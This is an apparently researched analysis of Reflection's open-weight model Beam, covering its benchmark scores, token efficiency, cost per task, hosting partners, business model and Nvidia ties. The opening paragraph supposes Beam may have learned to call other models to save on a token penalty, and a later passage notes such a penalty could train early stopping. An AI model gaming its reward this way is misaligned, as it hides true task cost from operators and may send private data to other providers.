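Beam may have asked other models for help more because of the reward than out of ingenuity. A stronger model's answer can turn a likely failure into a success. If the penalty counted only the tokens Beam wrote, as the simplest version would, Beam could also save tokens by having another model do the reasoning. A company that measured only Beam's own output would then underestimate the cost of a task. If the company chose Beam to keep its data on its own servers, it would also have to block these requests, because each one could send part of that data to another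 AI provider.

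## Test scores, tokens used and cost per task

When Reflection announced Beam, it compared the model with other open-weight models on public benchmarks, mainly for coding and agent work.

In Terminal-Bench 2.1, a model must complete a command-line task, such as repairing a broken build or setting up a server, and a script checks the result. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives the code as it was before a programmer fixed the problem, and its own fix must pass the project's tests. SWE-bench Pro works similarly, but its tasks are harder, come from more varied software and often require changes to several files.

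| Benchmark (% of tasks solved) | Beam | Other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.1 | GLM-5.2: 81.0; Kimi K3: 88.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 65.5 | GLM-5.2: 62.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9 | Inkling: 77.6 |

Beam and GLM-5.2 have almost the same score on Terminal-Bench 2.1. If this version has about as many tasks as the 89 in version 2.0, the gap between them is smaller than one task. Kimi K3 did clearly better, failing 11.7% of the tasks compared with Beam's 19.9%. Someone who gave both models this kind of work would have to step in about 1.7 times as often with Beam.

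The SWE-bench results are harder to trust. OpenAI, which helped create SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 after finding that many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests, and that models' training data had included some of the solutions. Outsiders cannot check whether Beam's training data also included them, because it is private. SemiAnalysis calls SWE-bench Pro popular but problematic, though it considers DataCurve's DeepSWE test a close approximation.

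### Three to four times less computation

Reflection also claims that Beam matches GLM-5.2's reasoning with three to four times less inference compute, as Pogorelec reported. This is an estimate, not a measurement of what the chips did. It follows a common rule of thumb:

computation ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens written

The factor of 2 is there because each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. It cancels out when comparing two models.

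GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website. Beam has 23.4 billion, so GLM-5.2 uses about 1.7 times as much computation per token. The rest of the claimed saving has to come from Beam's shorter answers. GLM-5.2 would have to generate 1.75 times as many tokens as Beam for a threefold saving, or 2.3 times as many for a fourfold saving. If Beam solved a problem in 30,000 tokens, GLM-5.2 would need between 53,000 and 70,000.

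The difference in active parameters is fixed, but the difference in tokens depends on the tasks and settings. GLM-5.2 has two reasoning levels, "high" and "max". Comparing with the lower one would probably show a smaller saving.

The formula also leaves out the text that a model reads, which is a serious omission for agents. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and in each step the model writes 700 tokens and its tools return 1,300. The model writes 35,000 tokens in total, but its input at each step is the whole conversation so far, which adds up to about 2.45 million tokens. A serving engine can reuse the keys and values from earlier steps, so that it processes each of the 65,000 tokens of tool output only once. Even then, the formula counts only 35,000 of the 100,000 tokens that the model processes.

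This can make the saving look larger than it is. If GLM-5.2 wrote twice as much as Beam on that job, the formula would give Beam a 3.4-fold advantage. But both models would have to read the same 65,000 tokens of tool output, and counting those reduces the advantage to 2.3-fold.

The formula has two other omissions, which less clearly favour Beam. It leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. This adds relatively little for Beam, because most of its layers look back only 512 tokens, but Z.ai had also introduced a form of attention in GLM-5 that needs less computation. The formula also leaves out server overhead, such as the time chips spend waiting for data. Counting that overhead might well increase Beam's advantage, because GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters in total and needs about one and a half times as much memory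 as Beam.

#### The missing competitor

Reflection published a chart of scores against tokens written. It includes GLM-5.2, two versions of Qwen 3.8, Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Meta's Muse Glimmer, but Marshall noticed that it leaves out DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known for efficiency.

Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compares favourably with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and cited Artificial Analysis in support. But the post he was referring to does not mention DeepSeek, and it praises Beam's token efficiency only "for its level of intelligence". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026) reproduces the post.

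That last condition matters because a weak model can use fewer tokens simply by doing less. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also has only 16 billion active parameters, so Beam has to generate about a third fewer tokens just to match its computation.

### What Artificial Analysis found

Artificial Analysis combines its test results in an Intelligence Index. FutureSearch gives Beam a score of 30, which placed it tenth among open-weight models, but does not say which version of the index this was. In the same article, FutureSearch also lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46, but that model scores 30 in version 5. Beam's score must therefore come from an earlier version, presumably 4.3.

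Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October, eleven days after Beam's release. Its *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten*, a comparison of open-weight models, gives Beam a score of 18 in version 5.0.1. FutureSearch gives the more precise figure of 17.7. The fall from 30 to 18 does not mean that Beam got worse, since the new version uses different and mostly harder tests.

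| Area (each 25% of the index) | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, office assignments for agents (15%); AutomationBench-AA, workflows in business software (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about professional documents (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to real software projects (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line jobs (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, research work on a command line (15%); CritPt v2, research-level physics (10%) |
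| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1, factual knowledge and avoiding made-up answers (15%); HLE-Diamond, expert questions (10%) |

Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the index, so developers have less chance of training on them, deliberately or by accident. The coding tests are also stricter than SWE-bench. In FrontierCode 2.0, an agent must produce a change the project's maintainer would accept, and one serious fault reduces its score for the task to zero. When version 5 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led this test with 46%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%.

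Beam's score of 18 is well below the 32 of GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Reflection says Beam matches. Part of the difference is presumably due to Z.ai's progress between the two GLM versions. Half of the index covers science and general knowledge, which matter less to the coding customers Reflection wants. The harness may also contribute, since Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode and CritPt in its own harness, Stirrup, and Reflection trained Beam in Mirror CLI.

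But the result also suggests that Terminal-Bench 2.1 had become too easy to separate these models well. Version 5 of the index uses a later edition, Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Artificial Analysis reported a best score of 67% at launch. For a customer choosing a model for difficult work, the new index is a better guide than Reflection's table, and a trial on the customer's own tasks is better still.

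Surge AI, which supplies training data and benchmarks, has also tested Beam on *DAYJOB*, its suite of professional tasks. On one of the *DAYJOB* leaderboards, Beam scored 1.2%. Inkling, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra each scored 0.4%, and several other models scored zero. These scores are so low that Beam's lead could be due to two or three lucky attempts.

#### How many tokens Beam writes

The early remark about token efficiency has proved accurate. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines time per task as the number of tokens a model writes divided by its output speed, so multiplying the published time by the published speed gives the number of tokens. Beam takes 2.1 minutes per task at 274 tokens a second, or about 35,000 tokens.

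The table below does this for several open-weight models and then applies Reflection's own formula for computation.

| Model | Index v5.0.1 | Active parameters | Tokens written per task | Computation (Beam = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 18 | 23 billion | 35,000 | 1 |
| K2 Horizon | 18 | 23 billion | 63,000 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) | 33 | 16 billion | 139,000 | 2.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 31 | 17 billion | 150,000 | 3.2 |
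| GLM-5.3 (max) | 32 | 40 billion | 119,000 | 5.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 104 billion | 72,000 | 9.3 |

K2 Horizon is the fairest comparison for Beam because it has the same score and about the same number of active parameters. It generates 1.8 times as many tokens, which is good evidence that Beam is token-efficient for its level of ability.

Antonoglou was also right that Beam is more economical than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which produces four times as much output and uses 2.7 times the computation. However, DeepSeek's model is far more capable. The index reports its results at maximum effort, and at a lower setting it would produce less output and score lower. It would be useful to compare the two with DeepSeek's effort setting lowered until its score matched Beam's 18, where it might use as little computation as Beam.

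The token averages include tasks that a model failed. If Beam stops early on hard problems, its average falls without any gain in efficiency. Antonoglou said a careless token penalty would train a model to do this. Separate token counts for solved and failed tasks would show whether Beam does.

### Price times tokens

Most price lists give only the price per token, but the cost of a task is that price multiplied by the number of tokens used. Marshall illustrates this with two imaginary models that fix the same bug. Model A costs $1 per million tokens and uses 30,000 tokens, so the fix costs 3 cents. Model B costs $2 per million tokens but uses only 10,000, so the fix costs 2 cents.

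Buyers seem to be paying more attention to the price per token. In a VentureBeat survey from September, 23% of respondents named it as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure, up from 11% in August. Buyers who compared only the price per token would choose model A and pay 50% more for each fix.

The example assumes that both models succeed. If model A fixes 90% of bugs and model B fixes 50%, each successful fix costs 3.3 cents with model A and 4 cents with model B, so model A is cheaper per fix despite its higher cost per attempt. This leaves out the time someone spends finding out that an attempt failed, which will usually cost more than the tokens.

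When Marshall wrote, buyers could not do this calculation for either of the new American models. Reflection had published token-use figures for Beam but no price. Muse Spark Open, which has nearly twice Beam's active parameters, cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, but Meta had not said how many tokens it used per task. The model runs at its highest reasoning effort unless developers change the setting, and Hugging Face advised them to lower it for easy tasks.

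### What Beam costs now

By November, at least five companies were selling access to Beam, including Baseten, CoreWeave and Together AI. Artificial Analysis puts the price at $0.23 per million tokens, a blend of the rates for input and output. By comparison, the price is $0.18 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling 2 Small, and $0.90 for GLM-5.3. K2 Horizon, which has the same score as Beam, is free through the institute that made it.

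Artificial Analysis' *Baseten* gives the average cost per index task for the models on Baseten's service. The figures date from late November and cover both input and output tokens.

| Model on Baseten | Index v5 | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam (NVFP4) | 18 | $0.45 | 1.3 |
| Kimi K3 (low) | 17 | $2.15 | 3.2 |
| Muse Spark Open (xhigh) | 25 | $1.77 | 4.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (max) | 28 | $1.39 | 20.6 |
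| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) | 32 | $0.81 | 11.7 |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | 32 | $3.45 | 12.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 | $3.26 | 8.7 |

Beam is the cheapest model in the table. It costs about a fifth as much as Kimi K3 at low effort, which has almost the same score. Muse Spark Open scores seven points higher than Beam but costs nearly four times as much.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a much tougher competitor. It costs 1.8 times as much as Beam per task and scores 1.8 times as high, so both cost about 2.5 cents per index point. That ratio is only a rough guide to value, because an index point is not a solved task. Still, Beam's low cost per task doesn't make it better value than DeepSeek's model, at least for a customer willing to use a Chinese one.

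Most of Beam's $0.45 cost evidently comes from input tokens. If its 35,000 output tokens accounted for the whole amount, Baseten would have to charge about $13 per million of them, more than fifty times the blended price. Training a model to generate fewer tokens therefore directly reduces only part of an agent's bill. It may reduce the rest indirectly, because an agent that takes fewer steps also reprocesses its conversation fewer times. This repeated processing also makes a host's price for cached input important to customers.

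#### Trying Beam first

A company can give each task to Beam first, run its tests on the result, and pass the task to a better, more expensive model if the tests fail. Each task then costs $0.45, plus the second model's price if Beam's result fails.

This saves money if Beam's success rate is higher than its cost divided by the other model's cost. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the second model, the threshold is 0.45 / 0.81, or 56%. It is 25% with Muse Spark Open and 13% with GLM-5.3. The plan works well for routine jobs or with an expensive second model, but makes little sense with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash unless Beam can complete most of the tasks. It also depends on having tests that catch bad answers.

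When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index, the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and cost $0.98 a task. GPT-6.1 Terra, also closed, cost $0.96 a task at its highest setting and ranked among the top ten models. A customer who can use closed models can therefore get about twice Beam's score for about twice the cost, and may need fewer people to check the work. This weakens the argument that companies should move to open models such as Beam to save money, except for companies that cannot send their data to a closed model's developer.

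The hosted price also makes it harder to save money by running Beam on your own server. To match the hosted price of $0.23 per million tokens, the $40,000-a-month server from the earlier example would have to process about 174 billion tokens a month, more than four times its assumed capacity. However, stored input takes a server much less work to process than new text.

#### Speed

Beam's best result in the independent tests is its speed. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks it third for time per task among all the open and closed models compared, behind two OpenAI models at low effort settings, GPT-6 Luna (0.5 minutes) and GPT-6.1 Terra (1.2 minutes). Artificial Analysis' *Baseten* shows that Beam is the fastest of 22 models on Baseten.

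These times cover only the model's output, so an agent that waits for a slow test suite will take longer. Still, a programmer may well prefer an answer in a minute or two to a better one in twelve minutes. Baseten offers a faster version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but it takes twice as long as Beam and costs $4.86 a task, eleven times as much.

Baseten serves Beam in NVFP4, the smallest of its three formats, which probably contributes to the low price and the speed.

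### Beam's place among open models

Artificial Analysis' comparison of open-weight models shows only one model per developer, so it is not a complete ranking. The comparison and the list of models on Baseten together include eleven open-weight models that score higher than Beam in version 5, so Beam is twelfth at best, tied with K2 Horizon.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which estimates general ability from a wider set of tests and uses a different scale. Beam is not among the twelve entries in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. All twelve are from Chinese developers, including Tencent, StepFun and MiniMax, whose models are missing from the comparison by developer. Beam's actual rank may be well below twelfth.

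Among American models, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines Lab outscores Beam, at 31, with fewer active parameters and a lower price per token, but it takes 28.5 minutes per task against Beam's 2.1. Muse Spark Open scores 25, but its licence has restrictions that Beam's does not. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores 14, which is lower than Beam, but it is only about a quarter of Beam's size. An American company that won't use Chinese models and wants quick, inexpensive help with routine coding has good reason to try Beam. For harder work, it would do better to start with Inkling 2 Small.

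The best open models have moved further ahead since Beam came out. Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro when version 5 appeared, but it has since done so, and the model now leads the open-weight models by 13 points. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than five times as many as Beam, which means far fewer companies could run it themselves. FutureSearch gives Reflection an 11% chance of having the top open-weight model on the index at any time before 2028. The estimate is that high mainly because the top model changes every month or two and a single day in first place would count.

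## What the launch partners do

Most companies that try Beam will probably send requests to a copy someone else runs or start one on rented cloud servers, without ever downloading it themselves. Reflection therefore recruited more than 40 launch partners, which worked on making Beam available or connecting it to other software at release. Their roles vary widely, and a launch partner need not be a customer.

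| Kind of partner | What it does for a model like Beam | How it earns money |
|---|---|---|
| Large clouds, such as AWS and Microsoft | Offer the model beside the storage and security services that customers already use | Server rental or a charge per token |
| Specialist hosts, such as Baseten | Run the model on GPUs and sell access to it | A charge per token, or rental of GPUs reserved for one customer |
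| Model hubs, such as Hugging Face | Store the weights and deliver them to anyone who asks | Paid accounts and computing services |
| Makers of serving and fine-tuning software | Adapt their programs to the model's design | Support contracts or paid versions, though some are free community projects |
| Makers of agent tools | Let the model work inside coding and office software | Subscriptions |
| Hardware makers, such as Nvidia | Speed up the model's calculations on their chips | Chip sales |

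Only the first two groups normally sell access to a model. The software makers' work is less visible, but mistakes in it can ruin a launch. To open a file, for example, Beam writes a request in a particular format, which the serving engine has to recognise and pass to the harness. If the engine misreads the format, the agent stalls.

### AWS and Microsoft

Neither AWS nor Microsoft appears to have published its own announcement of which product offers Beam, in which regions and since when. Customers need these details because both companies offer models in two quite different ways.

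In AWS's Bedrock service, AWS runs the model and the customer usually pays per token without handling the weights. In SageMaker JumpStart, the customer picks a model from a catalogue, runs it on servers rented in its own AWS account, and pays for those servers by the hour. Microsoft's Foundry catalogue offers similar options.

AWS used the second method for two smaller open-weight models in August, according to its *Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen 3.8-27B models now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2026). Each of those models fits on one large GPU. Beam needs a much bigger server, which cloud companies offer only in some regions and often only by reservation. A German bank that has to keep its data in the European Union would have to find such a server in a European region, and AWS's status as a launch partner does not guarantee that one is available there.

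AWS also supplied some of the computing for Beam's training, and it sells models that compete with Beam. On 2 December, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers in regulated industries can run Anthropic's Claude inside their own data centres, on AWS equipment called AI Factories.

A bank that could not let its data leave its premises used to have little choice but an open-weight model. Some of these banks can now use a much more capable closed model. Beam is still cheaper, and banks can retrain it and keep it. An AWS AI Factory is also likely to be too large a commitment for a small institution. But Reflection can no longer assume that customers with strict data rules will choose between Beam and the Chinese models.

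### One request, three routes

Suppose a programmer at a bank asks a coding agent why a payment program rejects certain transfers. The harness runs on the bank's side and sends the question to Beam. Beam replies with a command to open a file, and the harness opens it and sends the contents back. After fifty such steps, whoever runs the model has received the question and every file and error message the agent looked at.

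| | Reflection's own service | A partner's hosted service | Beam in the bank's own cloud account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the bank's code | Reflection, and probably a company that rents servers to it | The host, and possibly a company that rents servers to it | Nobody else, though it sits on the cloud provider's machines |
| Who sets the price | Reflection | The host | The cloud provider, which charges for servers |
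| Who repairs a failed server | Reflection | The host | The cloud provider for hardware, the bank for software |

Reflection's free public beta suits a programmer who wants to try Beam for an afternoon. But the bank could not have budgeted for a service with no announced price, and free trials seldom come with an uptime guarantee. Before sending real code, the bank would also have to check whether the terms let Reflection keep the code or train on it.

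If the bank uses a partner such as Baseten, its contract is with that partner. The partner decides how long to keep the data, which of Beam's three number formats to run and what limits to set. If the agent gives worse answers than Reflection's benchmarks suggest, the partner's settings may be the cause, and Reflection has no obligation to investigate. A request can also pass through a service such as OpenRouter, which forwards it to one of several hosts. Another company then handles the code, and the next request may go to a different host unless the bank specifies one.

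If the bank runs Beam in its own cloud account, it copies the weights to rented servers and can block all outbound traffic, but it has to find the cause of most faults itself. If Beam keeps writing broken commands, the fault could be in the weights, the serving engine or the harness, each of which comes from a different supplier. Comparing the serving engine with Reflection's reference implementation can show whether the engine is the cause.

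None of these routes gives the bank an automatic claim against anyone if Beam's repair to the payment program is wrong and transfers go missing. Reflection's licence disclaims liability, and hosting companies generally accept it only for keeping the service available. A bank that wants someone else to take more responsibility has to negotiate and pay for it.

### Why partners matter on the first day

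Meta and Google can promote an open model to their existing customers and run it in their own data centres. Reflection was starting with its first model, and its staff was too small to support thousands of companies.

Partners also bring computing capacity. An interviewee in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* said of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that publishing the weights gives access to capacity that other people have already built and paid for. Reflection rents many GPUs but also needs them for training, and every request that Baseten serves leaves more of them free for that.

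Purchasing rules give Reflection another reason to want partners. A large company may take months to approve a new supplier, including security and legal reviews. If it already buys from AWS or Microsoft, it can often add a model to the existing contract, and it may have already promised to spend a certain amount there. A startup that sold only directly would lose many customers during the approval process.

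The delay would be especially damaging for a model, because models become outdated quickly. If serving engines had taken three months to support Beam, many customers would have first tried it in January, alongside newer models released after it. The configurations that Deutscher lists in the release let hosts start much sooner.

Launch partners cost Reflection some revenue. A customer who uses Beam through Baseten pays Baseten, and the Apache 2.0 licence doesn't entitle Reflection to a share. The two companies could agree on a share, perhaps in return for early access or engineering help, but a host that prefers not to pay can download the weights.

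### Earning money from a free model

The best-known dispute over this problem was between AWS and the software company Elastic. Elastic released its search program, Elasticsearch, under Apache 2.0, and AWS sold a hosted version without owing Elastic anything. In 2021 Elastic moved new versions to stricter licences. AWS then developed the last Apache-licensed version into a competing program, OpenSearch.

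Reflection could also choose a stricter licence for its next model, and it would have one advantage over Elastic. AWS could keep improving the old search program, whereas a host with only the first Beam would soon be offering an outdated model. Training a good successor costs far more than maintaining a search program. Reflection would still have little leverage over the host, which could switch to one of many other open-weight models.

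Selling tokens is unlikely to support the company. Reflection owes SpaceX $150 million a month. To bring in that much at the current blended price of $0.23 per million tokens, it would have to sell about 650 trillion tokens a month. For comparison, the web-hosting company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' applications to models from many developers. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) puts the gateway's total traffic at tens of trillions of tokens a month.

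This comparison is a little unfair, because Reflection rents the SpaceX chips partly to train future models, and investors expect to pay for that. But even to earn the $60 million a year that FutureSearch forecasts for the end of 2027, Reflection would have to sell about 22 trillion tokens a month at that price. Competing hosts would be selling the same model without having to recover the cost of training it.

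Reflection plans to sell other things. Its website describes four layers, and only the first is a model. The second, called the "open core AI stack", is software for customising models and running agents. In an "open core" business, the basic product is free and customers pay for additions to it. The third layer, the AI factory, is the equipment and staff needed to run that software at full scale. The fourth is finished applications built on the factory.

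The idea behind the plan is sensible. TBPN Digest notes that open weights make deep customisation possible but no easier. A trading firm may have twenty years of private records but nobody who knows how to train a model on them. Olson reports, citing unnamed sources, that a weaker open model combined with good company data can sometimes match the most expensive systems. If that is true for the firm's work, the training is worth far more to it than the tokens, and Reflection is a natural company to hire because it knows how it made Beam.

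However, the comparison with Red Hat makes Reflection's position look stronger than it is. Red Hat sells tested versions of Linux with security fixes and support, but it pays for only part of the development because programmers at many companies write Linux. Reflection pays for all of Beam's training and will have to pay again for each successor. Consulting firms can also offer to customise Beam, and some of the launch partners already sell fine-tuning. Reflection also needs enough customers who want a lot of help and would not rather buy a better closed model that needs less of it.

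### The Korean AI factory

Reflection's largest announced project of this kind is in South Korea. On 16 March 2026, it signed a memorandum of understanding with Shinsegae Group, a retail conglomerate, to jointly build and operate an AI data centre, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Strategic Partnership with U.S. Reflection AI*. Its planned capacity of 250 megawatts would reportedly make the centre the largest of its kind in the country.

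Shinsegae and Reflection plan a joint venture. Shinsegae would find the land, construct the building and arrange power, permits and financing, according to w.media's *Shinsegae Group joins hands with Reflection AI to build sovereign AI factory*. Reflection would provide chips, models and engineering. Baxtel's *Shinsegae Group, Reflection AI to Build 250MW AI Data Center* adds that Reflection would also design and operate the equipment inside. Shinsegae intends to sell computing from the site to Korean companies and government agencies.

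The project is very large for both companies. If each GPU needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 250 megawatts could run around 125,000 GPUs, twelve times as many as Reflection used for Beam's reinforcement learning. At the commonly quoted cost of about $50 billion per gigawatt, the finished centre would cost roughly $12.5 billion, nearly three times what Reflection is known to have raised. The plan therefore depends on whether Shinsegae can finance it and on who pays for the chips that Reflection is supposed to provide.

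Both partners call the project "sovereign", meaning that Korea would control its own AI. Open weights help, because Korea could keep running the model if Reflection went bankrupt or Korea and the US fell out. But a US company would operate the equipment, and US law can require American companies to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. A Korean ministry might reasonably want its own staff to run the servers before calling the project sovereign. The deal is also part of US export policy. The Korea Times' *Shinsegae teams up with US tech firm* (2026) describes a US Department of Commerce programme to export complete packages of American AI technology, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, attended the signing. The Star's *US touts S. Korea data centre deal as win* (2026) reported that the Trump administration presented the deal as a success for that programme in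 its race with China.

In April the two companies added a second project, which would use AI throughout Shinsegae's retail business. The Asia Business Daily's *Pursuing Retail Business with U.S. AI Firm Reflection AI* lists product sourcing, ordering, pricing, logistics, inventory and customer management as the areas it would cover. The project is much smaller than a data centre and could show results sooner. If Beam can help a department store order the right amount of stock, Reflection will have a concrete result to show other retailers.

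Shinsegae signed both agreements months before Beam was finished, so they are weak evidence of Beam's quality. A memorandum of understanding also usually leaves the parties free to withdraw, and this one included no price.

### What the number of partners proves

Forty launch partners is a respectable number for a company's first model. It shows that many firms thought Beam was worth some of their engineers' time, and it lets customers move to another host if one raises its prices or closes.

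Hosting Beam does not show that anyone is buying access to it. A host that already runs dozens of models can add another at little cost, particularly when the developer supplies the configuration files and the licence is free. If nobody used Beam, Baseten could use the GPUs for another model it offers. The number of companies known to be selling access to Beam in November was only about an eighth of the number of partners. Others may offer it in ways that public price comparisons do not cover, and many partners, such as the toolmakers, were never going to sell access.

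Reflection pays AWS for computing, and Nvidia is an investor and supplier as well as a partner. Such companies have reasons to support Beam's launch whether or not they expect customers to want it. It would be much better evidence of demand if a partner had replaced another model with Beam in its own product or promised to buy a certain amount of computing for it.

### How much companies use open-weight models

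Figures from Vercel's gateway suggest that demand for open-weight models grew very fast in 2026. Their share of the gateway's tokens was 11% in April and 29% in June. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reported that it reached 56% in August. On 19 October, heise online (2026) reported that the share was above 70% in the latest index.

Olson's sources, by contrast, say that open-weight models account for only a small part of enterprise use. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Vercel's percentages count tokens, while Olson's sources were talking about a market where companies spend far more money. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models received only 14% of estimated spending on Vercel's gateway in August.

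These shares imply that a closed model's token cost nearly eight times as much as an open one's, on average:

(86% ÷ 44%) ÷ (14% ÷ 56%) ≈ 7.8

A price gap that wide makes open models look unimportant in spending figures even when companies use them heavily. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on a closed model and moves half its tokens to an open one that costs an eighth as much. It now pays $50,000 for the closed model and $6,250 for the open one. The open model handles half the tokens but accounts for only 11% of the spending. That is good for the customer but worrying for a developer that hopes to live on token sales.

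Vercel's customers are not typical either. They build web applications, and many are startups that can change models in an afternoon. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reported that only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June. A fairly small number of heavy users may therefore account for much of the traffic. The figures also exclude banks that contract directly with Anthropic and banks that run open models on their own servers, so they miss some use of both closed and open models.

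Better figures on open-model adoption may not exist. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measurements "incredibly imprecise". He relies mainly on data from OpenRouter and three hosting startups, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI. The large cloud providers probably serve a lot of open models too, but he has not seen them publish usage by type of model.

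Chinese models also accounted for most of the growth on Vercel's gateway. DeepSeek alone had 22.6% of all tokens in June, more than three-quarters of the open-weight total. In July, open-weight models' share of spending more than doubled to 8.6%, and Vercel attributes over 90% of that increase to Moonshot and Z.ai. These customers evidently did not mind where a model came from, or cared more about the price. Reflection is counting on customers who have avoided Chinese models, and the gateway's data don't show how many of them were waiting for an American one.

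Moonshot's experience shows how quickly a good open model can spread. Its traffic on the gateway more than quadrupled in July, nearly all of it from the new Kimi K3, and most of that demand was new rather than taken from older Kimi models. heise online also reports that customers are becoming more willing to switch, which makes them more likely to try a newcomer such as Beam but also more likely to leave it later.

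There is little public evidence yet of who uses Beam. Reflection does not appear to have named a paying customer for it or said how many tokens it processes. The government deals that Forlini mentions and the Korean project both came before the release. Hugging Face counts downloads, but a high count would be hard to interpret. A hospital that downloads Beam once and runs it for 5,000 employees adds one download, an automated test that fetches the files every night adds about thirty a month, and people who use Beam through Baseten add none.

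## Nvidia as investor, supplier and maker of rival open models

Nvidia is one of Beam's launch partners, but it has much closer ties to Reflection than most of the others. It is a major shareholder and makes the chips Reflection trained Beam on. It also gives away its own open models, called Nemotron, which compete with Beam for many of the same customers.

### How money and chips move between the companies

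Nvidia led Reflection's $2 billion funding round in October 2025 and contributed about $800 million, according to Open Source For You's *Nvidia Backs Reflection AI With $800M In Pursuit Of Open-Weight AI*. Riley (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more*, cites the same figure from the Financial Times as Nvidia's total investment in the company. Nvidia therefore seems to have put little or nothing into the later round.

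Nvidia's $800 million bought roughly 8% to 10% of Reflection, depending on whether the $8 billion valuation included the new money. At the later $25 billion valuation, that stake would be worth $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The gain is unrealised, and accounts differ on whether the later round had closed by April. Riley reports that it had, while Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026) says Reflection was still raising the money.

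Reflection mostly gets its Nvidia chips by renting them from other companies.

| From | To | What changes hands |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reflection | About $800 million, in return for shares |
| Reflection | SpaceX and Nebius | Rent for servers with Nvidia chips |
| SpaceX and Nebius | Nvidia | Payment for the chips |
| Companies that host Beam or run it themselves | Nvidia, often through a server maker | Payment for more chips |

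The Next Web's *SpaceX lands $6.3bn compute deal with Reflection AI* (2026) describes Nvidia as on both sides of the trade. Nvidia's $800 million investment in Reflection would cover a little over five months of Reflection's rent to SpaceX. Nvidia doesn't receive that rent, but SpaceX has good reason to order more servers if its current ones are fully rented.

Nvidia has also been steering potential customers to Reflection, including foreign governments that want their own AI systems, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia-Backed Reflection AI Seeks $2.5 Billion at $25 Billion Valuation*. Such systems need many chips, and the data centre Reflection and Shinsegae plan in South Korea could hold around 125,000 GPUs. Nvidia might therefore earn more from one project of that size than its whole stake in Reflection is worth.

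Nvidia has a similar arrangement with Thinking Machines Lab, which makes the competing Inkling models. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026) reported a new investment in March and an agreement to supply at least one gigawatt of computing power. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website that distributes Beam's weights, for $12.9 billion.

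### The Nemotron models

Nvidia announced the Nemotron 3 family in three sizes in December 2025. Nano has about 30 billion parameters and uses up to 3 billion per token. Nvidia gave approximate figures of 100 billion and 10 billion for Super, and 500 billion and 50 billion for Ultra. Like Beam, all three are mixtures of experts. Many of their layers use a design called Mamba, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of storing keys and values for every earlier token. Beam saves memory on long texts by limiting most of its layers to the previous 512 tokens.

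Nvidia released a newer model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, on 15 October 2026, the day before Reflection published Beam's weights. According to gen-ai.news' *NVIDIA Releases Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 120B Open Multimodal Agent Model* (2026), the model has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and accepts up to a million tokens. It reads images as well as text. Nvidia released two smaller models at the same time, called Bolt, for devices outside data centres.

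| | Beam | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nemotron 3 Ultra (as announced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 501 billion | 120 billion | About 500 billion |
| Active parameters | 23 billion | 12 billion | Up to 50 billion |
| Approximate size in NVFP4 | 282 GB | 68 GB | 281 GB |

The NVFP4 version of Super VL fits on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop computer with 128 GB of memory, while Beam needs at least two data-centre GPUs. But the Spark would be slow, because it reads memory at 273 GB a second and must read nearly 7 GB of weights for each token. Without speculative decoding, a single user would get at most about 40 tokens a second. At that speed, a task of 35,000 tokens, Beam's average on the Artificial Analysis index, would take about 15 minutes.

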